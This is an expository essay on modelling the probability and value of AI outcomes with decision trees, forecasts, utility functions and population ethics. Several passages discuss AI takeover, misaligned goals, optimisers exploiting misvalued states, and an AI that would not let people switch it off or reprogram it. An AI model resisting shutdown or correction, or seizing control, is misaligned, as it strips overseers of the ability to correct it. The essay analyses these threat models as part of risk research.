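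But counting more routes can also push an estimate too high. TFD, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6 percent. If a cautious analyst rounds each up to 5 percent, that chance rises to 40 percent. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation. They instead say that the case for disaster is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and the exaggeration stays implicit.

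We can't tell from either fallacy which way a particular estimate is wrong. A fair test is to estimate the probability of the same ending using a short chain, a long chain and a list of routes, and to investigate any large difference between the results.

### Trees made of questions that time will answer

Carlsmith's premises are hard to check before it is too late to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, looked for earlier events that would change a person's estimate of the danger. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

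On a conditional tree, each question has two answers, and the forecaster estimates the probability of the final outcome under each. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent and the chance of some warning event by 2030 at 20 percent. If the event happens, their estimate rises to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, their estimate falls to 5 percent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. On average, the answer will move the estimate by 8 percentage points. There is little reason to ask a question that would only move the estimate from 10 percent to 11 or 9.75 percent.

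McCaslin and colleagues measured this *value of information* by collecting conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters. They compared the questions from their trees with the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times more informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Eight people is a small sample, and popular questions are a weak baseline, since most people who ask about AI aren't trying to predict extinction. The measure also depends on what the superforecasters *expect* to learn, so someone who misunderstands how AI could cause a catastrophe may find the wrong questions informative. Still, the method deals with part of the multiple-stage problem, because it requires forecasters to state how their later estimates would change after each answer.

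The institute later put some of the questions online. The final question in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and forecasters can answer it conditional on each of four nearer-term indicators. A world where eight billion people live under permanent AI rule would count as a "no".

### One p(doom), several different futures

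An estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among other outcomes. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four junctions of their tree, so they made up sets of probabilities that each imply a p(doom) roughly matching what well-known people have said. They put Yoshua Bengio's name beside the set called Radically Agnostic, Amodei's beside Machines of Loving Grace, and Elon Musk's beside Grok Will Know Better. They state that the probabilities are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to these people.

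Their table gives only the inputs and the total probability of doom. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probabilities of the other endings. Radically Agnostic is the earlier case in which every junction is a 50/50 chance.

| | Radically Agnostic | Machines of Loving Grace | Grok Will Know Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives (p₁) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI takes over (p₂) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
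| Its goals are misaligned (p₃) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It can't correct its goals (p₄) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Ending:** no transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Ending:** transformative AI, no takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| **Ending:** doom, by either route | 18.75% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| **Ending:** aligned and correctable AI, abundance | 6.25% | 10.5% | 64.8% |

The probability of doom rounds to about 20 percent in both of the first two columns, but the best ending has a probability of 10.5 percent in the second and only about 6 percent in the first. The outcomes in between differ even more. The probability that transformative AI doesn't arrive in the period is 50 percent in the first column and zero in the second. In the third column, doom is only slightly less likely than in the other two, but the best ending is about ten times as likely as in the first.

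On this tree, the best ending after a takeover is more likely than doom only if (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) is more than one half. If the two kinds of failure are equally likely, each must have a probability below about 29 percent. Someone who gives misalignment and permanent rigidity a one-in-three chance each would expect doom more often than abundance after a takeover, even though those odds may sound fairly hopeful.

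### Are the good endings rarer?

The table can't settle this, because its authors chose the inputs, but it does show that the answer depends on what counts as good. Good endings are rarer than doom in the first two columns if only the fourth ending counts, but more common than doom in all three if a world with powerful AI, faster growth and people still in charge also counts.

People who expect good endings to be rare usually argue that many things must all go right: developers must choose suitable goals, training must instil them, and the goals must survive later changes to the AI. Growiec and Prettner add that there may be no second try, because an AI that has taken control wouldn't let people switch it off or reprogram it. Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical arguments that a small error in the goals might be enough to prevent a good ending.

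The simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with a finite number of possible states, each of which people give a value from 0 to 1. Researchers train an AI until its values differ from people's on at most a fraction β of the states, and then deploy it. As the AI's power grows, it makes the states it values most increasingly likely. Its values are *catastrophic* if, in the limit, people get the worst state on their own scale.

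If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues give the example of two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is right about three-quarters of the states, and it will cause the crash. If people consider some states perfect, the AI causes a catastrophe only if it undervalues all of them and overvalues a worst state. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, it would have to be wrong about at least 101. In a second model, where states vary continuously, catastrophic values can pass the test however strict it is.

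These theorems show that catastrophic values can get through the test, but not that they probably will. Suppose we pick one of the four railway settings at random and replace the AI's value for it with a random number between 0 and 1. The AI still chooses the best setting 75 percent of the time and causes the crash only 2.5 percent of the time.

A bigger world makes this much worse. Suppose there are a million states, the best of them worth 0.9 to people, and an AI values all of them correctly except 50, which it values at random. The chance that at least one of the 50 looks better to the AI than the true best state is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. A perfect optimiser therefore picks a state it has misvalued almost every time, despite being right about 99.995 percent of them. Whether people survive then depends on what an arbitrary state is like for them.

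In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that nearly all possible outcomes have a value close to zero, which is much worse than today's world. In their example, a humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and leaves the world as it was, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world into something we would hardly recognise. They argue that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the AI is capable enough, because nobody could supply the enormous amount of information needed to specify a safe one.

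The results depend on the AI knowing its environment and maximising the objective completely. They also assume that the designer's objective can reflect what people want but contains no further information about the particular world in which the AI will act, so nobody adjusts it after seeing which loophole the AI has found. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that modern AI development produces. But developers also train models to imitate human actions, which the paper classes as a different kind of objective, and they revise their training between models. It is also uncertain whether a trained AI ends up maximising the score from its training.

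Both papers also give reason for hope. If the AI in the world of a million states picked at random from the top 1 percent instead of taking the best, it would choose among 10,000 states, at most 50 of them mistakes. Its chance of choosing a mistake would fall from 99.5 percent to at most 0.5 percent. Engineers call such a design a *quantilizer*, and Cross and colleagues recommend limits of this kind. Marklund and colleagues similarly find that restricting an AI's capability by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable. But a restricted AI does less well than a perfectly aligned one with no restrictions, and a competitor may be tempted to remove the restrictions.

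The philosopher David Thorstad criticises an older group of mathematical arguments that AIs with many different goals would all seek power, and would thereby disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe. *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the theorems behind this reasoning and traces them through two well-known models. A theorem about which actions keep an agent's options open is far from showing that billions of people would lose control of their future. Gaps in the proof are a reason to keep the conditional probabilities away from 100 percent, though they don't make AI safe.

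Carlsmith makes a more practical case for good outcomes. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking may work. Testing may reveal most of the problems, and developers may fear lawsuits and regulators enough to fix them. After deployment, containable failures would lead to recalls and new laws, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. None of this requires anyone to specify human values perfectly in advance, so it avoids the assumption that the formal results depend on most.

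Soares doubts that the warnings will come or that people will heed them. He thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. Covid-19 cost far more than that and was a warning about pandemics, yet he predicted that governments still wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would get a very different response. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident gives some support to both views, since it helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing, but Anthropic's own steps so far are modest.

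The argument that good outcomes are rare is therefore strongest for one ending, where an extremely powerful AI with a fixed goal takes control and people get nearly everything they could want. It is much weaker for worlds where people limit what AI may do and keep correcting it. Those worlds may be less wonderful, but how much less is a question about values.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

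Surveys suggest that most AI researchers don't consider good outcomes rare. When the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, about 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

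Depending on how the survey worded the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Experts in building AI also aren't necessarily experts in forecasting how governments and companies will behave, which several of Carlsmith's premises are about. And the survey predates the AI agents and incidents behind the current debate about pacing.

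A public forecast divides the future into the five worlds of Aaronson and Barak. On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters had reached these figures by October 2025:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Futurama (AI as a mostly helpful tool) | 29.9% |
| AI-Dystopia (AI as a mostly harmful tool) | 26.3% |
| Singularia (superhuman AI that treats people well) | 18.3% |
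| AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together | 25.5% |

In the forecast, the two good worlds have a combined probability of 48.2 percent, but Singularia, the one with the most extreme benefits, has less than one chance in five. Paperclipalypse and AI-Fizzle share a single figure of 25.5 percent, so the forecast doesn't show whether the forecasters thought Singularia or Paperclipalypse was more likely.

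The Metaculus question closes at the end of 2049, and nobody will collect points if AI has killed everyone by then. As Growiec and Prettner note, forecasters can therefore predict survival without risking their scores, which probably makes the Metaculus forecast too optimistic. The bias could be small, since many people forecast out of interest and try to be honest, but later scoring can't correct it.

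### Working with estimates this far apart

Estimates of p(doom) that Growiec and Prettner collected range from below 0.01 percent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, for Yudkowsky. Some of this gap arises because people define doom differently. In March 2026 the mean Metaculus forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 percent is for an earlier date, 2070, but it also counts outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. LeCun and Yudkowsky would still be far apart if they used the same definition, because they disagree about how AI works.

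An average of probability estimates can depend heavily on the method used. The same collection lists about 20 percent for Bengio and 0.38 percent for a group of superforecasters. Their simple average is 10.2 percent. Another common method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts back, which gives 3.0 percent. The simple average gives much more weight to the higher estimate, while the second method gives more weight to confident estimates near zero. There are arguments for both, but a single averaged figure doesn't show which method was used, and here the choice changes the result by a factor of more than three.

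Averaging experts' inputs is usually worse than averaging their final answers. Suppose disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and one expert gives each a 90 percent chance of failing while another gives each 10 percent. Averaging their inputs gives 50 percent at every step and a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. Averaging their final answers, 72.9 and 0.1 percent, gives 36.5 percent. Each expert's estimates reflect one view of how AI works, so averaging them step by step produces a set of estimates that neither expert believes. The analyst can avoid this by running the tree once for each expert.

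The next step is to check whether the decision would change anywhere in the range. In the worked tree, catastrophe under Build has a probability of 35 percent. If this probability becomes *c*, and the proportions among the good endings and among the bad endings stay the same, the value of Build is about 3.77(1 − *c*) − 2.86*c*. It falls to the value of Hold when *c* is about 42 percent. On these invented values, people who say 1 percent and people who say 25 percent would both build, so their disagreement doesn't affect this choice. A disagreement between 25 and 70 percent does affect it, because people who say 70 percent would not build.

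Growiec and Prettner's scenarios show that keeping the proportions fixed is a strong assumption. Suppose we score their endings with the values from the worked tree: 10 for abundance, 1 for any ending without a takeover, and about −2.86 for doom, the average of the tree's two bad endings.

| Scenario | Doom | Abundance | Expected value | Better than Hold (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0.84 | No |
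| Machines of Loving Grace | 19.5% | 10.5% | 1.19 | Yes |
| Grok Will Know Better | 15.2% | 64.8% | 6.25 | Yes |

The first two scenarios have almost the same p(doom) but lead to opposite choices. The one with slightly more doom favours building because its probability of abundance is about four percentage points higher. A range for catastrophe alone would not show this. The low, middle and high estimates each need to cover every ending, with probabilities that add up to 100 percent and reflect a view somebody could actually hold. If the choice still differs between them, the analyst needs either better evidence or a decision rule that works without one agreed probability.

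## Putting values on the endings

In the worked tree, flourishing is worth ten ordinary futures, and the worst ending is as bad as a hundred ordinary futures are good. These numbers are invented, which is fine for practising the arithmetic, but anyone facing the real decision needs values they can defend and needs to know what it means to call one future ten times as good as another.

### What a value scale needs

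The zero and the unit of a value scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. The worked tree sets extinction at 0 and an ordinary future at 1. Adding 100 to every value would give Build 101.45 and Hold 101, still 0.45 apart. Multiplying every value by ten would widen the gap to 4.5, and Build would still score higher. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between endings, which aren't a convention.

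We can set these ratios by asking people to choose between an ordinary future for certain and a gamble that gives flourishing with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If someone is indifferent at some *p*, then 1 = *p* × (value of flourishing), so flourishing is worth 1/*p* to them. A value of 10 therefore means that a 10 percent chance of flourishing, with a 90 percent chance of extinction, is as good as an ordinary future for certain. Many people who would call flourishing "ten times as good" would refuse this gamble, so 10 is too high for them.

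The same method works below zero. If the worst ending is valued at −100, extinction is as good as a gamble with a 1 in 101 chance of that ending and an ordinary future otherwise. If the gamble offers flourishing instead of an ordinary future, the chance rises to 1 in 11. Asking someone what chance they would set in each gamble is a useful check on their values. Someone who answers 1 in 101 for an ordinary future and 1 in 50 for flourishing has implied that flourishing is worth only about 2.

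The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines quantities of value by gambles like these. The method works only for people who can compare any two gambles and whose rankings aren't circular, so they can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles must not change which one they judge better. They also must not judge any ending so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. MacAskill adds that a person can judge a gamble better and still think it wrong to take, for example because it would impose a large risk on other people.

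Answers to such questions already include a person's feelings about risk. Someone who wants a 30 percent chance of flourishing before giving up an ordinary future may think flourishing is only 3.3 times as good. Or they may think it is ten times as good but hate risking extinction. In either case, 3.3 is the right number for an expected-value calculation, but an analyst who then applies a risk-averse rule to it will count the person's dislike of risk twice.

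### How good the best ending could be

Economists usually estimate the value of a richer future with a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner use a standard one:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. At C = 1, utility is zero, the same as for death. θ measures risk aversion and determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as C rises. At θ = 1, the formula would divide zero by zero, so economists use its limit, the natural logarithm of C.

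When θ is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − θ is negative, so C^(1−θ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility then approaches but never exceeds 1/(θ − 1). At θ = 2, for example, the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, which has a ceiling of 1. When θ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling.

Consider people who consume ten times the minimum and whom AI makes a thousand times richer:

| θ | Utility before (C = 10) | Utility after (C = 10,000) | Ceiling | After ÷ before |
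|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.32 | 49.5 | None | 14.9 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 9.21 | None | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1.11 |

A thousandfold rise in consumption makes life four times as good at θ = 1 and 11 percent better at θ = 2. Consumption would have to rise a billionfold to make flourishing worth 10 at θ = 1, and no rise would be enough at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1 because most of the estimates they cite from people's actual behaviour are in that range. They also warn that applying such a number to the extinction of humanity is "uncharted territory".

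The result also depends on the level of consumption below which life is worse than death. Instead of assuming a subsistence minimum, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses what Americans will give up to reduce their risk of dying. This implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. At θ = 2, the paper's version of the formula gives a year of life today a utility of 6 and a year with infinite consumption a utility of 7. At θ = 1, a thousandfold rise in consumption increases utility from 6 to 12.9, making life about twice as good instead of four times as good.

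Jones's numbers also imply that life is no better than death at a consumption of about $99 a year if θ = 1 and about $5,700 a year if θ = 2. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year and plainly don't think they would be better off dead. The curve with the ceiling (θ = 2) therefore fits badly at low incomes, which is a reason to distrust it at incomes nobody has ever had.

A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* complained that the conclusion follows from an assumption in the formula. If extremely good futures count as only slightly better than ordinary ones, people won't risk much to reach them. The complaint is correct, but the assumption isn't arbitrary, since extra money seems to matter less to people who already have a lot.

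Consumption may not measure everything that AI could provide. Jones finds that longer life avoids the ceiling, because an extra year at a given standard of living is worth as much as the year before it, apart from any discount for time. In Bostrom's 2026 model, successful superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If an ordinary future is worth 1 and every year counts equally, flourishing is worth 35 even if nobody gets richer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than people with far less money, but thought that advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into wellbeing, such as greatly expanding people's mental capacities.

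### Near-best futures as a narrow target

So far flourishing has had a single value. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* that futures which all look wonderful to us may differ enormously in value. They imagine a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, with a restored natural world and minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. They compare it with the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They conclude that, on many moral views, the common-sense utopia has only a small fraction of the best future's value.

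A single flaw could account for the difference. If digital minds matter morally but people own them like software, most of the population may be much worse off than it could have been. If only conscious experience matters, a civilisation devoted to art and friendship wastes resources that could have produced far more bliss. If art and friendship matter in themselves, a universe full of blissful minds without them has lost almost all the value it could have had. People could live contentedly in any of these worlds without noticing the flaw.

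MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

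The model assumes that the factors are independent, which makes good futures look rarer than they may be. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about population and wellbeing. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as when they are independent. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, the average future would be worth 0.5.

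MacAskill and Moorhouse's more systematic argument is about how value grows with resources. On an *unbounded* view, they take value to be proportional to the amount of good, so twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that used every galaxy would fall far short if, as they expect, the best use of matter and energy produces much more value than typical uses.

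A *bounded* view puts a limit on how good things can get. One might expect this to make near-best futures easier to reach, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it usually doesn't:

- If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is tiny. Over such a small range the curve is almost straight, so value is again proportional to resources.
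- If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things have separate limits, a minute amount of suffering can spoil everything. Say that one star's worth of happiness gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and one star's worth of suffering gets more than halfway to an equal lower limit. A civilisation around 10²² stars, with suffering around only one of them, then gets less than half the possible value.
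- If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, many futures count as nearly the best. But then a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of happiness and suffering can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

The last kind of view makes a near-best future fairly easy to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible, partly because of this tipping effect and partly because a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look preferable.

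MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion implies that, on the views they call fussy, a 60 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, can be better than a guaranteed world that seems truly wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitive. Because they use gambles to define their scale of value, someone who would judge the guaranteed world better has by definition given it more than half the value of the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply only that a consistent theory behind that judgement is hard to construct. The main dispute is whether to trust the theory or the judgement, and their survey of theories doesn't settle it.

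In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant argued that if people will probably miss a narrow target, they should instead improve things steadily from where they are. Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb, and he hoped that both approaches would recommend similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He also warned that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bleak future, because a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's, and all its joy would be real.

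The argument affects priorities as well as the value assigned to flourishing. In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and its future is worth 10 percent of the best possible one if it does. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 2 percent of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). On these numbers, a company that builds AI safely but locks in mediocre values would still lose most of the future's potential value. However, MacAskill isn't sure that people can do much to make surviving futures better, and he regards that as the strongest argument against his approach.

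### What extinction costs

Extinction is set at 0 on this scale, so the value of any other ending is the amount lost if extinction happens instead. For an ordinary future that loss is 1, but what the 1 includes depends on whose lives count.

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it shortens the lives of people who exist anyway. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that about six billion people would lose an average of 40 years each. He thought this would be a very large disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. At the same average, eight billion people would lose about 320 billion years of life.

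On an impersonal view that adds up all wellbeing, the loss from extinction also includes every worthwhile life that would have followed. Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ biological humans at once. If a population of that size lasted a billion years, the loss would be 10³² years of life, or about 3 × 10²⁰ times the person-affecting loss. Including digital minds would make the loss much larger.

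Jones compares the certain death of a tenth of the population with a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, so his model treats them as equally bad, as would a simple person-affecting count. On the impersonal view, the second is far worse because the survivors of the first could still have descendants.

An impersonal view can favour Hold over Build, even though it makes the best futures so valuable, because it also raises the value of Hold. Suppose an ordinary future still has a 90 percent chance of leading to the same flourishing a thousand years later. A thousand years is only a millionth of a billion-year future, so the delay loses almost no value, and flourishing now is worth only about 1.11 ordinary futures. Even without the worst ending's −1.0, Build comes to 0.2 × 1.11 + 0.45 = 0.67, which is less than Hold. But if an ordinary future means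 that humanity stays on Earth forever, flourishing could be worth billions of ordinary futures.

People alive today can't wait a thousand years, so on the person-affecting view the ratio is still Bostrom's 1,400 to 40, and Build comes to 0.2 × 35 + 0.45 − 1.0 = 6.45. The two views can therefore support opposite choices even when every probability is the same.

#### Creating happy and unhappy people

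Many people hold a view between these two. They think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, because of what that child would suffer, but they don't think there is a similar duty to create a happy child for that child's own sake. Philosophers call this *the asymmetry*. People often defend it by arguing that a miserable person exists and can complain about having been created, while a happy person who was never created isn't there to miss anything. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it is better never to be born, argues similarly that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

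The asymmetry lowers the value of flourishing by counting only the benefits to people who exist anyway. It still counts all the victims of the worst ending, including those the ending creates, so that ending remains just as bad. An analyst who values flourishing by the extra years of life for present people, but puts a future full of newly created victims at −100, is relying on the asymmetry and should say so. On a stricter person-affecting view, most of those victims wouldn't count either. Bostrom points out that today's choices affect which sperm meets which egg, so a different choice would usually lead to different people, and none of the victims would be worse off than they otherwise would have been.

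The first of two well-known objections is that almost any long future contains some miserable people. If their suffering counts against that future and other people's happiness doesn't count in its favour, a future with a trillion new happy lives and a thousand new wretched ones is worse than extinction, setting aside its effects on people alive now.

The philosopher John Broome has made a more formal objection to the view that creating a person is neutral. If the view is right, a world where we create someone with a wellbeing of 5 is exactly as good as one where we don't create them, and so is a world where we create the same person with a wellbeing of 10. The two worlds where the person exists must then be equally good, but the one where they have a wellbeing of 10 is clearly better. Defenders can reply that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly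 as good as a world without them, so the comparison has no precise answer. This avoids the contradiction, but without precise comparisons an analyst can't put the endings on a single scale.

### How far below zero the worst endings lie

The value of the worst ending, a future full of torture, has to come from ethics because the economists' formula doesn't cover it. Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below the subsistence minimum, so nobody in their model is ever worse off than dead.

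*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On moderate versions, happiness can outweigh suffering, but only in much larger amounts. On stronger versions, no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. Negative utilitarianism, the most extreme version, counts only suffering.

One argument for a high exchange rate is that many people would refuse a day of the worst torture even if years of bliss were to follow. A second is that in most real cases one person suffers and another benefits, and my happiness does nothing to compensate you for your pain. The philosopher Karl Popper also argued that helping a person in agony is urgent in a way that increasing the happiness of someone who is already doing well is not.

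People's refusal to accept torture in exchange for pleasure shows that the worst pain they can imagine outweighs the best pleasure they can imagine, but people know very little about how good experience could become. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Dostoevsky's claim that he would give ten years of his life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. They reasonably suspect he was exaggerating, but people may also exaggerate what they would give up to avoid pain. Evolution may have made extreme pain stronger than extreme pleasure, because an injury can end an animal's chance to reproduce, while one good meal adds little to it. Engineers designing digital minds wouldn't have to keep that imbalance.

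The argument about compensation is harder to answer, since even with better technology the victims and the beneficiaries are different people. But the argument also applies to small harms. Anyone who builds a road accepts that a few people will die on it so that many others can travel. If no benefit to one person could outweigh harm to another, almost every large project would be wrong.

R. N. Smart made the classic objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, pointing out that under this view a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity would have a duty to do so, because this would end all suffering. Suffering-focused writers generally reject that conclusion in practice and recommend reducing the risk of the worst futures instead. They cite the value of cooperating with people who have other goals, and the chance that their own moral view is mistaken.

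Views on which no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering have a different problem. A long series of pains, each very slightly milder than the last, could run from torture down to a mild headache. If happiness can outweigh the headache but not the torture, a barely noticeable difference somewhere in the series must matter more than any amount of happiness. People with such a view also can't use the value scale, because they would reject every gamble with even a tiny chance of the worst ending, and no finite negative number for that ending would represent this.

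MacAskill's own draft estimate is that suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. We can convert this into a value for the worked tree by supposing that the worst ending is a mirror image of flourishing, with as many minds suffering as intensely as the others would have been happy:

| Weight of suffering | Worst ending | Build | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 2.35 | 1 |
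| 4 | −40 | 2.05 | 1 |
| 10 | −100 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 14.5 | −145 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −7.55 | 1 |

The worked tree's −100 corresponds to the top of MacAskill's range. Build beats Hold only while the worst ending is above −145, or a weight of 14.5 on suffering relative to happiness. For someone who thinks suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness, Hold is better by a wide margin, even though the worst ending has only a 1 percent chance of happening.

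Treating a cruel future as the mirror image of a happy one is a guess, since it could be much larger or smaller. If it were ten times the size, the worst ending would be worth −100 with suffering and happiness weighted equally. The table also keeps the other values fixed, although every real future contains some suffering. If an ordinary future had 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, it would be worth 1 at equal weights and −1 if suffering counted double, which would make Hold worse than extinction. This is plausible, since MacAskill and Moorhouse think the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

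### Trading one value against another

In the worked tree, the probabilities determine exactly how the best and worst endings trade off. Build beats Hold when

0.20 × flourishing + 0.45 + 0.01 × worst ending > 1

With the worst ending at −100, flourishing must be worth more than 7.75. Each extra point of value for flourishing lets the worst ending be 20 points lower, because flourishing is 20 times as likely. The ways of valuing flourishing described above therefore allow very different worst endings:

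| Basis for valuing flourishing | Flourishing | Build beats Hold while the worst ending is above |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold consumption, θ = 2 | 1.11 | Never, even if the worst ending counts as 0 |
| Thousandfold consumption, θ = 1 | 4 | −25 |
| The worked tree's invented value | 10 | −145 |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 35 | −645 |

Many people don't fully accept any single moral view, and it is tempting to average the values from several. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how risky this is with an example in which someone finds three views equally plausible:

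| Future | No limits on value | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Their cautious policy has a 5 percent chance of the best future, a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. Their ambitious policy has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst. If we average the values as they stand, the cautious policy is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333.

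But each column has its own unit, and making the best future worth 1 in all three was a choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit plausibly agree about how bad suffering is. To make them agree on the worst future, we have to multiply every number in the first column by 10,000. The cautious policy is then worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. The ambitious policy is now the better one, although the probabilities and the moral views are the same as before.

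Running the tree separately for each view avoids choosing a common unit. Here the ambitious policy ranks higher on the view with no limits and the cautious one ranks higher on the other two, so the person still has to decide how much influence to give each view.

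## Finding the branches that decide the answer

People who disagree about the numbers on a decision tree can still agree about what to do, because many of the numbers could be badly wrong without changing the choice. *Sensitivity analysis* finds the numbers that would change the choice if they were wrong.

The analyst first multiplies each ending's probability by its value. In the worked tree, these products add up to 1.45 for Build, with the worst ending subtracting 1.0, so Build is 0.45 ahead of Hold. The analyst then calculates how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, to erase that lead.

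Build loses its lead if flourishing is worth 7.75 instead of 10, or if the worst ending is worth −145 instead of −100. Build would still tie with Hold even if an ordinary future reached through Build were worth as little as extinction.

Probabilities are more awkward because they have to add up to 100 percent, so a percentage point taken from one ending must go to another. Moving one point changes the expected value by a hundredth of the difference in value between the two endings.

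| One point moves from | To | Change in Build's value | Points needed to erase its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary future | Extinction | −0.01 | 45 |
| Flourishing | Ordinary future | −0.09 | 5 |
| Flourishing | Extinction | −0.10 | 4.5 |
| Extinction | Worst ending | −1.00 | 0.45 |

The choice between Build and Hold may depend more on the probability of the worst ending than on whether the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), is 30 or 35 percent. Moving five points from extinction to an ordinary future lowers the probability of catastrophe from 35 to 30 percent but adds only 0.05 to Build's expected value. Even if all 45 points of the ordinary future went to extinction, raising the probability of catastrophe to 80 percent, Build would still equal Hold. Yet raising the worst ending from 1 to 1.45 percent, and lowering extinction by the same amount, removes Build's whole advantage while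 the probability of catastrophe stays at 35 percent.

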